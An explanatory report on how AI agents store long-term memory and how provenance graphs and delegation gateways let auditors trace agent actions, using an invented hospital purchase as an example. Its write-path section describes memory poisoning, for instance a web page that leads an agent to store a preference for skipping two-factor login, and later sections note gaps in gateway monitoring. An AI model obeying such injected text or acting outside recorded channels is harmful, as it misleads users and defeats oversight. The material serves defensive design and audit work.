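# Controlling What AI Agents Store in Memory and Tracing What They Did: Write Gates and Execution Provenance

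## How an AI agent remembers, and what its records contain

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, runs the tool calls the model generates, and continues until the model produces a final answer. People use agents to write software, handle email, do research on the web and buy things. Many agents keep notes from one session and read them back in the next, so a sentence an agent read on a web page in March can affect what it does in April. Most agents also leave some record of their work.

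Both habits raise questions of accountability. The first is what may enter the agent's memory. A *write gate* is a check that admits, rejects, holds back or labels a proposed memory. The second is whether anyone can work out afterwards why the agent did what it did. *Execution provenance* helps answer this by recording how the steps and documents in a run are related. Understanding either idea requires knowing how a run works.

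### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that reads a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message.

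All the code that runs between model calls is the *harness*. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The distinction matters for accountability because the harness is ordinary software, which can apply a rule every time. For example, Claude Code lets users attach handlers that run at fixed points, such as just before a tool runs, whatever the model does, whereas the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

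The model keeps nothing between calls, so the Codex harness resends the whole session history (messages, tool calls and tool outputs) with each request. This history must fit in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

In this format, each tool output in the prompt carries the identifier of the call that produced it, so the harness can trace the text to its source. The text the model writes next has no identifier showing its sources, and it may draw on anything in the context window.

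When the history grows too long, the harness replaces older parts of the run with something shorter, a process called *compaction*. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary, which became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically above a token limit. The replacement includes an encrypted item, as Bolin explains, so a user who inspects the compacted history cannot read everything the model carries forward.

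Compaction loses information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, uses the term "summarization drift" for the way repeated summaries drop rare details. In its example, an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly survives one summary but is gone by the third. This is a thought experiment, and Du reports no measurement for it, but Anthropic's glossary contains a similar warning that instructions a user gives only in conversation may not survive compaction.

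### Memory that outlasts the session

*Long-term memory* is a store that outlasts a session and that the harness reads into later ones. Claude Code's "auto memory" is an example. Claude writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index file at the start of every session in that project. Claude Code also keeps a transcript of every session on disk, but this is not quite long-term memory, because reloading it when the user resumes the session only continues the old history.

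For a definition general enough to cover most products, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe a memory system as three parts, (*S*, *W*, *R*):

- *S* is the persistent store.
- *W* is the write function, which takes the current context and produces an update to the store.
- *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries.

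Du's version of the write function also takes the old contents of the store as an input. This fits practice better, since many systems merge, correct or delete entries. Neither definition has a separate term for the source of a piece of content, so a system that needs this information has to include it in the context and then in the entry.

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds. *Factual memory* holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. *Experience memory* holds past actions and how they turned out. *Procedural memory* holds instructions for doing a task, which the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. They consider a bad entry most consequential in procedural memory because it governs execution directly. Other authors borrow their terms from psychology. In Du's survey, "semantic" memory corresponds roughly to factual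 memory and "episodic" to experience memory, while "working memory" is the context window.

Entries can also move between kinds. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format three times, after which the agent stores the general rule that this user prefers day before month. The rule is easier to use than the three episodes, but harder to check unless the system keeps the episodes too.

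Retrieval differs considerably between products. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which is made by the AI lab Nous Research. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes puts a fixed snapshot of its memory in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every request) when a session starts, so every request includes those entries, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

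### Four ways into the store

The *write path* is the series of steps by which content in a run becomes an entry in long-term memory. Dash and colleagues found four such channels, which they distinguish by what starts the write and by who or what decides the content.

| Channel | What starts the write | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to store something | The instruction; the agent stores what it is told |
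| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming content, which the model compares with the policy | The model, judging whether the content fits the policy |
| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt together with the model's summary |
| Finished task into skill | Something about the run itself: a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, a success | The model, judging that the run makes a reusable procedure |

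An explicit instruction is the simplest way to get an agent to store something in memory. Under the rule in OpenClaw's documentation, for example, the agent writes something down when someone says "remember this". But a language model receives instructions and data as one continuous sequence, so a web page containing the words "Remember for future sessions" can trigger a write much as a user can. In an example from Dash and colleagues, such a page gets the agent to store a preference for skipping two-factor login.

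Under a standing policy, the system prompt tells the model to save relevant or important information, and the model decides what qualifies. Incoming text can therefore be saved even if nothing in it looks like a command. Hermes adds periodic nudges to this instruction, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. The criteria are vague, and a relevant false statement meets them as easily as a true one.

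Compaction is a channel into long-term memory only where the harness also uses it as an occasion to write lasting memory. In Codex, compaction shortens the history of the running session, and Bolin's account of it involves no long-term store. OpenClaw's harness does write lasting memory. Shortly before compacting, it runs an extra turn to remind the model to save whatever should last, and the user usually doesn't see this turn. Dash and colleagues point out two weaknesses in compaction. Compaction prompts typically include no instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart, and whoever supplies outside content has some influence over when compaction happens, because that content takes up room in the context window.

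Dash and colleagues use Hermes as their example of the last channel. After a task, the model can write up what it did as a *skill*, a file of instructions for later use. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can also modify or delete any skill. Dash and colleagues found no inspection of content before Hermes writes a skill file, but the current documentation mentions an approval gate that users can switch on for these writes.

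The same documentation describes a command for asking Hermes to turn "how I just deployed the staging server" into a skill. Under Dash and colleagues' rule, this counts as an explicit instruction because the user started it, even though the resulting file might be identical to one the model decided to write unprompted.

They call the first channel a direct write and the other three inferred writes. This is probably the most useful distinction in the scheme for anyone designing a gate. The text stored by a direct write should match something in the input, and a program can look for the match. An inferred write stores new text written by the model, and the sources of that text may be anywhere in the context window. Dash and colleagues add that a model cannot reliably tell where content came from once several sources share a context.

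In the systems they describe, there is typically no check at all between the model's decision to write and the storage of the entry. That is where a write gate would sit. Its absence is what makes *memory poisoning* practical: an attacker gets false or hostile content into the store once, and the content affects later sessions without further effort. (Their test attacks succeeded in planting an entry about half the time, averaged over the two agents.)

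Dash and colleagues use the term "write authority" for whoever decides the content. This can be confused with the *authority* of a stored memory, which is what the entry is allowed to justify, given where it came from.

### Log, span, trace, provenance

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them determine what an investigator can find out. The first three come from monitoring ordinary software. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used project for instrumenting programs, defines a *log* as a timestamped message from a component. The message need not belong to any particular request, and it usually lacks context such as where in the program the call came from.

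A *span* is one timed unit of work. It has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and, unless it is the outermost span, its parent's identifier. Spans with the same trace identifier form a *trace*, and their parent identifiers link them into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives worked examples. For an agent, the outermost span could be the user's request, with a span beneath it for each model call, tool call and memory write.

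In this tradition a trace follows one request through a system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly for agents, to cover the recorded artifacts of a run: instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, and the final response. The broader sense is more useful, because a span showing that the agent fetched a page at 10:14 is of limited help if nobody saved the page.

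Memory also makes tracing harder, because an agent can write an entry in one trace and act on it weeks later in another. OpenTelemetry's span links join traces in cases such as a queued job that runs later, and they would work well enough for memory entries. But links are optional, so developers have to build the harness to create them.

*Provenance* describes relations, such as whether step B used what step A produced. A trace can show that B came after A, or ran inside it, but this doesn't establish that B used A's output. Wang and colleagues refuse to treat order in time as a relation. Their scheme represents a run as a graph with typed links and builds on an older standard from the World Wide Web Consortium.

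W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) applies to anything with a history, cars and paintings included. It has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea.
- An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

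In PROV, "agent" has a broader meaning than "AI agent". It can be a piece of running software, the employee the software acts for, or the company that published a document.

Relations connect the types. An activity *uses* one entity and *generates* another, and the second entity may be *derived* from the first. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and generated the painting, yet the painting does not derive from that paint. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the first entity must also have influenced the second. PROV does not specify how to establish that influence.

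PROV also does not guarantee that a record is true. According to the documentation for prov, a Python library for the standard, a PROV record captures someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. The standard makes these accounts exchangeable, but whether to believe one depends on who produced the record and how.

### An invented purchase

In this invented example, a hospital uses a purchasing assistant built on a language model. In March, an employee asks it to compare online file storage vendors. The assistant reads on one vendor's website that the vendor is approved for regulated data, which at a hospital means patient records. The system prompt includes an instruction to save useful facts about vendors, so the assistant saves the entry "This vendor is approved for regulated data." Five weeks later, another employee asks for storage for patient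 files. The harness loads the entry, the model picks the vendor, and the assistant places the order, although nobody at the hospital had approved the vendor.

The error was storing a claim by the vendor, an interested party, as plain fact without naming the vendor as its source. There may be no attacker, and the vendor may even hold some approval from some body for some kind of data. In the terms above, this is factual memory written under a standing policy.

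A gate that screens for suspicious wording would have let the entry through, since the sentence contains no command and nothing odd. A gate that screens for usefulness very likely would have too. A gate that considers the source could reject the entry or hold it until the hospital's purchasing office confirms it. It could also store the entry as the vendor's claim, with a label that allows its use in a comparison but not as grounds for an order. The label helps only if something checks it when the order goes out. Rejecting everything from vendors' websites would be simpler, but it would also discard prices and delivery times, for which those sites are the natural source.

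All of this assumes that the gate has the entry's source. If the assistant saved the entry right after opening the page, the harness could plausibly supply the source. If the entry came out of a compaction after twenty pages from nine vendors, the gate would have to rely on the model to report the claim's source, or treat everything from that session as no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy page.

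If no gate existed and the hospital wanted to know how the order came about, what it could learn would depend on what the harness had recorded.

| Record | What it could hold in this case |
|---|---|
| Log | A line with the time and the amount of the order |
| Span | The order call, with its start, end and arguments, under the second employee's request |
| Trace | The whole second session, including the loaded entry; the March session is a separate trace |
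| Provenance | The March session used the vendor's page and generated the entry; the later session used the entry and generated the order; the page is attributed to the vendor |

The last row requires the harness to have given the entry an identifier, kept that identifier through any later rewriting of the memory file, and recorded the page alongside it. If the harness stored only the page's address and the vendor has since edited the page, the hospital can tell which page the assistant read but not what the page contained at the time.

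Even the full chain doesn't show that the entry caused the order. The later session used the entry, but the assistant might have chosen this vendor on price alone. How strongly a record of use suggests influence depends on how memory is retrieved. If the harness loads all of memory at the start of each session, as Hermes does, every session "uses" every entry, so the record doesn't help identify which ones mattered. If the model has to search, as in OpenClaw, a recorded search for approved vendors that returned this entry is decent evidence, but not proof. For stronger evidence, the hospital could *replay* the second session without the entry and see whether the assistant still places the order. It would need the original prompt and tool outputs, and it would need to run the replay several times because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

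## A formal account of what a record can and cannot show

Replaying the hospital's second session could show that the stored entry changed the order, but not that it justified the order. Justification depends on what the entry means, regardless of what the assistant did with it. Wang and colleagues base their account of agent records on this difference. They give a test for each of the nine types of link in their graph and work out which tests an ordinary log can satisfy.

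### Artifacts and occurrences

The graph is G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. The function τ gives each node a type, λ gives each edge a relation name, and α attaches attributes such as timestamps and trust labels. Two nodes can have several edges between them, sometimes with the same relation name, which matters for citations.

Some nodes are actors (the user, the model, a tool), which serve only to assign responsibility. Every other node is either an evidence unit or an execution unit. An *evidence unit* is an artifact whose content someone can compare with other content, such as a web page, a tool output, a memory entry or a claim. An *execution unit* is an event, such as a model call, a tool call or a memory write, that has an actor and a time interval and is identified by the fact that it happened.

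A single log line often contains a tool call, its arguments and its result. Turning the log into a graph splits that line into an execution unit for the call and evidence units for the arguments and the result. The split is useful because whether the call happened is a separate question from whether its result is true.

### Nine relations and their tests

The relations fall into four families, according to the kind of evidence that establishes them. In the table, "step" means an execution unit.

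| Family | Relation | Connects | Holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | Evidence → claim, final answer or step | The evidence, taken as given, gives the claim or the step enough warrant |
| | Contradict | Evidence ↔ evidence | The two contents cannot both hold at the same time |
| | Invalidate | Evidence → claim, memory entry or step | Later evidence with enough authority contradicts the target or removes its precondition, so nobody may rely on the target any more |
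| Content derivation | Derive | Evidence → evidence | The second content is a transformation of the first, such as a copy, an extract or a summary |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Evidence or step → step | The source caused the step to happen at all |
| | Depend-on | Step → evidence or step | Had the target been absent or different, the step would have had other arguments or behaved differently |
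| Procedural dependence | Use | Step → evidence | The harness supplied the artifact to the step |
| | Generate | Step → evidence | The step produced the artifact |
| | Update | Evidence → evidence | A new version replaces the old one in the same location, such as the same memory key |

An annotator establishes semantic support by reading the two contents. The agent's behavior is irrelevant, because a passage can support a claim even if no agent ever retrieved it. Warrant is "enough" when it exceeds a threshold that the annotators fix in advance, so two teams with different thresholds will draw different graphs. A step has no content of its own, so the annotators have to write down its precondition (the proposition that must be true for the step to be justified) and judge the evidence against that.

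Because Support takes a memory entry as given, it doesn't depend on who wrote the entry. The entry "This vendor is approved for regulated data" supports the claim that the vendor may store patient files, even though the vendor wrote it. Of the nine relations, only Invalidate has a condition about authority, which is that the new evidence must be at least as authoritative as whatever the target rested on. Anything else a system needs to know about a source's standing has to go into a trust label on the node.

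A Support edge also cannot point to a memory entry, since the definition allows only claims, final answers and steps as targets. The graph therefore cannot directly represent that the vendor's page warrants the entry, which is roughly what a write gate decides. The nearest equivalent is a Support edge to the step that writes the entry. Someone must then state the precondition of the write, for example that the purchasing office has confirmed the approval. This may be an advantage, because a gate needs a definite condition to check.

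Contradict and Invalidate often occur together but mean different things. Suppose in May the purchasing office publishes a list of vendors cleared for patient data, and this vendor isn't on it. The list contradicts the claim that the vendor may store patient files. It also invalidates that claim, because the office has more authority here than the vendor. The claim stays in the graph, marked as invalidated, so an auditor can still see that the assistant once relied on it. The list does not clearly contradict the memory entry, since some other body may have approved the vendor.

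Content derivation concerns where the words came from. If a model summarizes a page wrongly, the summary still derives from the page, but the page does not support it. A scheme with only one kind of "source" link could not represent that error.

Causal dependence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the usual test is to replay the run with the source removed or changed. Trigger concerns whether a step happened, and Depend-on concerns how it was filled in. A guardrail that blocks a tool call acts on the first, while a check on where an argument came from acts on the second. Trigger is easier to establish in one case, when the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error, because the dependence then holds by construction and the harness can log it.

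Procedural dependence mostly comes straight from the log. People most often read too much into the Use relation. If a model call uses ten passages, the log has ten Use edges whether the call depends on all of them or only one.

A tool output may change an agent's action without justifying it, so one family can apply to a decision when another does not. Wang and colleagues would often record that case as Use and Depend-on, without Derive or Support.

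The nine relations do not include order in time, because order does not establish dependence and the timestamps on the nodes already record it. Order can still rule out a relation, because a step cannot depend on something that did not yet exist. A missing edge means only that nobody has established a dependence.

### The purchase as a graph

The formal definition covers a single run. The hospital's purchase took two sessions, so drawing it as one graph assumes that the harness kept the memory entry's identifier between March and April. The nodes are:

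- *p*, the vendor's page (evidence)
- *w*, the March step that wrote to memory (execution)
- *m*, the stored entry (evidence)
- *q*, the second employee's request, which in this version includes a price list (evidence)
- *z*, the model call that chose the vendor (execution)
- *c*, the claim "This vendor may store patient files", which the model wrote while choosing (evidence)
- *k*, the order call (execution)

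The order's arguments, its confirmation and the assistant's closing message would add more nodes, but these seven are enough to show how the method works.

| Edge | Reason for it | In the support view? |
|---|---|---|
| Use(*w*, *p*) | The harness supplied the page to the March step | No |
| Generate(*w*, *m*) | That step produced the entry | No |
| Derive(*p*, *m*) | The entry restates the page | Yes |
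| Trigger(*q*, *z*) | The harness called the model because the request arrived | No |
| Use(*z*, *q*) | The harness supplied the request | No |
| Use(*z*, *m*) | The harness supplied the entry | No |
| Generate(*z*, *c*) | The model call produced the claim | No |
| Support(*m*, *c*) | The entry, taken as given, warrants the claim | Yes |
| Trigger(*z*, *k*) | The harness placed the order because the model requested it | No |
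| Depend-on(*k*, *m*) | In a replay without the entry, the order goes to another vendor | No |

The last edge is Depend-on because the employee had asked for storage, so some order would have gone out even without the entry. The entry affected only which vendor received it. If the replay had ended with no order, the correct edge would have been Trigger(*m*, *k*).

### The support view

*Evidence tracing* is a view of this graph for readers who want to know what justified what. Wang and colleagues define it as a projection, meaning a function that takes the full graph and returns a smaller one, with these rules:

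- It keeps every Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edge.
- It discards every Use, Generate, Trigger, Depend-on and Update edge.
- It adds a *support-candidate* edge from a piece of evidence to a claim or final answer if content could have traveled from one to the other through at least one step, and nobody has yet recorded Support or Invalidate between them.
- It keeps the evidence units that still have an edge, along with any step that is the target of a Support or Invalidate edge.
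- It keeps contents, timestamps, trust labels and the origin of each edge, but drops details of execution such as the actor's identity and the number of retries.

Someone should check each candidate edge, because it shows only that the content was available, which is much weaker than showing support. To find the candidates, one follows Derive and Generate edges forwards and Use edges backwards, from an artifact to the step that consumed it.

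The projection keeps two of the ten edges in the purchase graph, Derive(*p*, *m*) and Support(*m*, *c*), and adds two candidates. The first runs from the page to the claim, because the page's content went into the entry, the model call used the entry, and that call generated the claim. The second runs from the request to the claim through the same model call. The projection adds no candidate from the entry to the claim because a Support edge already connects them.

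The order is missing from the view because no evidence in the run supports that step's precondition, which is that the hospital has approved the vendor for patient data. If the annotators had written the precondition as "the vendor is approved for regulated data", the entry would support the order almost word for word, and the view would show the order as justified. Whether the record makes the purchase look proper therefore depends on the wording of one sentence in an annotation guide.

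A second run uses a different model in the harness. The model receives the same request and the same entry, and writes the same claim at the same moment, but picks the vendor for its price. Replaying this run without the entry leaves the order unchanged. The run also differs from the original in that its first order call times out and the harness tries again. Its full graph therefore has no Depend-on edge from the order to the entry, and it has an error message and a second order call that the original lacks. Yet the two runs have identical support views, down to the timestamps. A reader of the view couldn't tell whether the order was based on the vendor's claim or on price, and might miss that the hospital could have ordered twice.

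Wang and colleagues state this loss of information as a general property of the projection. They also claim that runs with different orderings share a view, which is too strong. The projection keeps timestamps, so such runs share a view only if the surviving nodes have the same times in each.

The view is still useful for the questions it was designed for. In a worked example, the projection keeps seven of twenty edges and adds four candidates, one of which connects a memory entry to the final answer. New evidence in that run contradicts the entry and invalidates a claim based on it, so the candidate shows an auditor that discredited content may have reached the answer. In a flat log, the auditor would have to find that path by hand.

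### Where a link comes from

Every edge has an *origin*, which determines how far a reader can rely on it. An *instrumented* edge comes from the harness, and anyone with the log can reproduce it. An *inferred* edge is a later judgment by a person, a model or an experiment. A *declared* edge is the agent's own assertion. (Candidate edges have a fourth value, "derived", because the projection computes them.)

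Use and Generate are always instrumented. Trigger is instrumented when the harness starts a step in response to an event, and Update when the memory store keeps versions; otherwise each is inferred. Depend-on is always inferred. Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive are either inferred or declared.

Citations show why the record has to include the origin of each edge. When an agent cites a page for a claim, the graph gains a Support edge with the origin "declared". If an annotator reads both texts and agrees that the page supports the claim, the graph gains a second Support edge with the origin "inferred". The agent has made a citation error if only the declared edge exists, and has failed to credit a source if only the inferred edge exists. A system that stored a single unlabeled edge could not measure either kind of mistake. The reasons a model gives for its actions also count as declared,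 so they are not by themselves evidence of what influenced it.

The harness can log seven of the ten edges in the purchase graph. The other three, which matter most to the hospital, are that the entry restates the page, that the entry supports the claim, and that the order depended on the entry. More detailed logging would not capture them. Whether the order depended on the entry is a question about what would have happened without it, and the log covers only the run that took place. Whether the entry supports the claim is a judgment about two texts, and even a complete log contains only the texts.

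*Trace assurance* is a separate attribute that describes how the record is protected against later changes. Its values are *logged*, *tamper-evident* and *attested*. A trace that is only logged is as trustworthy as whoever holds it. A tamper-evident trace lets a reader detect later changes. Attestation, in security generally, adds signed evidence about what produced the record. Even a perfectly protected trace can contain an inferred Support edge that is mistaken.

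### Replay and annotation instead of finer logs

For agents that auditors must later examine, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step rather than recording as much detail as the budget allows, down to single tokens. They recommend spending the money on replay and on an annotation protocol with a fixed threshold and published figures for how well annotators agree. Without replay, they add, an audit can reconstruct what happened but should not make counterfactual claims about causes.

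This argument rests on definitions and does not measure costs. Its central point seems right. A token-by-token record of the hospital's April session would contain the entry, the request and the order, but it would not show whether the order would have gone elsewhere without the entry.

This advice works only if "step level" means recording the complete contents of each step, though it could easily be misread as permission to log less. Replay needs the prompt, the tool outputs, the model version and the state of memory, so it would be impossible from a log that holds names and times but no contents. According to the same survey, tool-using agents also require provenance for individual parameters, which is finer than a whole step. A harness can meet both requirements by storing each argument separately inside the step's record, but the budget advice alone does not explain this.

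The number of replays is a larger problem. According to Wang and colleagues, testing dependence takes one replay per candidate edge. When a harness resends the whole history, as the Codex harness does, every model call uses every earlier tool output. A session with 200 tool calls and no compaction therefore has about 20,000 pairs of model call and tool output, more than anyone will test, even before repeating replays to account for the model's randomness. An investigator who asks only about the hospital's storage order needs far fewer, one set of replays for each artifact that the ordering step used. Replay is therefore practical only for a few suspicious actions, which have to be identified some other way. The replays also need simulated tools so that they don't place the order again.

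Removing one item at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose the assistant had saved two entries from the vendor's site, and either alone would have led it to choose that vendor. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so the order depends on neither entry under the definition of Depend-on, although removing both would change it. Investigators can test groups of entries, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of entries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in scoring provenance graphs, where annotators can defend several different graphs for the same run. One remedy they consider is keeping only the edges that replay shows to be necessary, but they note that this discards cases with more than one sufficient cause.

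The rule that logging never establishes Depend-on probably also needs an exception. If ordinary code in the harness copies a vendor number from a database record into the order, the dependence follows from the code, just as it does when the harness triggers a retry. The survey makes this exception for Trigger but not for Depend-on. The rule still holds for values that pass through a language model, which includes nearly everything in the hospital's case. The survey also accepts information-flow tracking, which follows values as they move through a system, as a way to establish dependence. The tracking happens during the run, so a team has to build it in beforehand.

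Annotation is limited in a different way, because disagreement between annotators caps how accurate any score for Support can be. Paying for more labels doesn't make an ambiguous threshold or precondition clearer. Deciding in advance what must be true before the assistant is allowed to place an order may be the hospital's cheapest and most valuable expense.

### Under whose authority?

The nine relations omit authorization. Wang and colleagues considered adding an edge from an action to the policy that permitted it, but left the question open because the work they surveyed expresses permission only indirectly. They would accept a tenth relation if it answered a question that no combination of the nine can. There is a good case that authorization does. If a malicious web page causes an agent to send an email, an auditor needs to know both that the page triggered the email and that the agent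 sent it under the authority the user had given it.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that ordinary logs are sometimes not enough to determine the second fact. They define a *delegation* as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. One delegation can cover many sessions and traces, and the agent can pass part of it to other agents.

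In their example, a log contains five events from the same user and agent within a short period. The agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each event has its own trace. The events look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool (documents and Slack), and five when grouped by trace. The log contains no evidence for choosing one grouping over the others.

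The general proof defines the observable record as (*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attr): the events, the causal links between them, and attributes of each event such as the actor, the action and the time. It assumes that the attributes do not encode which delegation an event belongs to. A separate relation, *R*<sub>auth</sub>, gives the true assignment of events to delegations. The same events can be divided between two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, in more than one way. The record does not depend on the assignment, so it is identical for every such division, and no method can recover *R*<sub>auth</sub> from it alone.

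The proof is short because the conclusion is close to the premise: a log that omits the assignment does not determine it. Mishra and Sharad state it for two or more events, but with exactly two, their construction only swaps the names of the delegations. The grouping itself becomes ambiguous from three events onwards. (A separate six-event example in the paper fails as printed, because its two supposedly different assignments are the same. The proof doesn't rely on it.)

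How much this matters for an organization depends on facts that the proof leaves out. If each employee has only one task running at a time and the logs include the employee's name, the name and the time are enough to identify the delegation. They are no longer enough when tasks overlap, when agents retry after failures, or when one agent hands work to another. Adding a session identifier only partly solves this, because one delegation can produce several sessions and a flat identifier doesn't show which delegation led to which.

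Mishra and Sharad measured the effect on synthetic data in which between 10% and 40% of users ran overlapping delegations. They chose these settings as a stress test, so the results don't show how common the problem is in real companies. In a workflow with parallel reads across several tools, the median delegation was split into 35 causally separate pieces, and grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. In a workflow with many retries, the median was 4%. A hybrid method that merged traces, sessions, time windows and user identities recovered a median of 100%. However, the measure does not penalize wrongly included events, so a method that combines two delegations can still score perfectly.

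Their remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. A *gateway* sits between the agent and its tools and does four things:

- It issues an identifier for each delegation, tied to an authenticated user or service and a time of issue.
- It attaches that identifier to every tool call under the delegation, including calls by other agents that receive part of the task, and links each passed-on delegation to its parent.
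- It translates each tool's operations into common verbs such as read, write, share and invoke, so that one query covers all the tools.
- It marks an event as "unbound" if the delegation is missing, so that a gap in the record doesn't look like an action without a delegation.

The gateway treats anything the agent says about its delegation as an untrusted hint, and replaces a declared or inferred link with an instrumented one. For events that pass through the gateway, its grouping is correct by construction. The experiments don't test this independently, because the gateway also supplied the correct answers. In a small deployment with real tool calls, the extra fields took 247 bytes per event, and the added delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls.

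The event format makes the link to the parent delegation optional, but the guarantee for work passed between agents depends on that link. An implementation could fill in every required field and still fail to record which task a sub-agent was serving.

Other proposals address parts of the same problem. Kubernetes' *0033 observability*, a design proposal from the project behind a widely used system for running software on many machines, would pass along the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This would identify the person but would not distinguish between two of their overlapping tasks. IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a working draft at the internet's main standards body, requires that any receipt for a single action outside the original scope contain a cryptographic hash of its parent receipt, which links the two.

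Mishra and Sharad acknowledge limits to the gateway's guarantee. It covers only actions that pass through the gateway, so an agent with another route to a tool can act without being recorded, though an investigator may notice that expected calls to that tool are missing. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway. Finally, a user can split one task into many small delegations so that none looks alarming, and the investigator then has to search by user.

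The identifier also does not explain why an agent acted. In the hospital's case, the gateway would correctly attribute the order to the second employee's delegation, but she had asked for storage and had never seen the vendor's page. Connecting the order to that page would still require the March session's record and a replay.

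## What the literature surveys counted

The hospital could connect its order with the vendor's page only with a harness that records both sessions and the links between them. Three surveys from 2026 give some idea of how many published systems keep such records and how well they have been tested. All three found far more work on storing and retrieving information than on checking it. How reliable their numbers are depends on how each team chose its papers and what it accepted as evidence.

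### Seventy-one works from fifteen seeds

Wang and colleagues started from fifteen works and followed citations in both directions until they found no new works that met their criteria. The fifteen include PROV-DM, OpenTelemetry, three older works on computer security and two memory systems. The survey covers works that record, relate, constrain or evaluate the intermediate products of a run, and works that these build on directly. It excludes papers that evaluate an agent only by its final answer.

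The final set contains 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. The preprints cluster in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and monitoring, which are also the areas with the sharpest gaps. Wang and colleagues advise readers to give the survey's conclusions less weight in these areas than elsewhere.

The review covers 71 works, which were screened and coded jointly without an independent second coder, so it is unknown how often another reader would have disagreed. No count was kept of the rejected papers. The review calls itself curated rather than systematic mainly because its reach depends on the choice of seeds, and it limits its claims to works reachable from those seeds. This limit matters most for negative findings, because a research community that rarely cites the seeds or their descendants could have solved a problem without appearing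 in the review.

### Detail or breadth, seldom both

One main finding is that few systems both record fine-grained provenance and support several uses of it, such as verification, debugging and audit. The evidence is a 27-row table that lists each system's main use, which parts of a run it traces, in how much detail, and when.

The table lists only one use per system, so it cannot show that a system lacks others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that integration is limited. The columns on coverage and detail are better evidence for that claim. The five systems that check individual claims against sources trace only retrieved documents. Four of the six safety systems follow individual tool arguments, but they cover only tools and, in two cases, memory. Only two rows cover every part of a run (a set of annotated traces and a pair of monitoring frameworks), and both record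 whole steps rather than individual claims or arguments.

No row therefore has both breadth and detail. The hospital would need detail because its question concerns one claim and one tool argument, and breadth because the path between them runs through a web page, a memory entry and two sessions.

### What 25 benchmark entries label

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method. Wang and colleagues cataloged 25 benchmark entries, none of which tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action and its repair.

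For each benchmark and capability, they checked the released data first, then the paper, then the documentation. A benchmark gets the top rating for a capability only if it releases a correct label for each test case and reports a metric computed from those labels. It gets the middle rating if the capability appears in the released material without labels, or with labels for only some cases. Otherwise it gets the bottom rating.

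They then sorted the entries into six families and gave each family the highest rating any of its entries received. Two capabilities have their own rules. For provenance relations, the top rating requires labels for at least three of the nine relations. For recovery, a benchmark must score whether the agent repaired the damage.

| Family | Entries | Top rating for | Provenance relations | Recovery |
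|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved documents | 7 | Evidence labels | Middle (Support) | Bottom |
| Tool use | 4 | Tool calls | Bottom | Bottom |
| Memory | 2 | Memory | Middle | Middle (replacing stale entries) |
| Several agents | 2 | Multi-agent structure | Middle (responsible step) | Bottom |
| Finding faults in traces | 2 | Multi-agent structure | Middle (location of the error) | Middle (locating the failure) |
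| Provenance and security | 9 | Tool calls, memory, attacks | Middle (influence of a source on an action) | Middle (blocking an unsafe action) |

(One benchmark belongs to two families, so the entries add up to 26.)

Rating each family by its highest-rated entry overstates the family's coverage. For example, the security family's top rating for memory comes from one of its nine entries, a preprint. The bottom ratings are more reliable because they mean that no entry in the family covers the capability at all.

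No family reaches the top for provenance relations because no benchmark labels more than one of them. Lowering the threshold from three to two would not change this result. The rule makes coverage look slightly worse than it is in practice because it counts Use and Generate only when they are labeled, even though a researcher can read both directly from a call log. Coverage is still lacking for the relations that a log cannot supply.

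No benchmark family gets the top rating for recovery, because the benchmarks stop at detecting or preventing a failure. Wang and colleagues argue that more benchmarks of the same kind would not fill either column, because people build them by writing new tasks. The benchmarks lack labeled relations and runs that others can replay.

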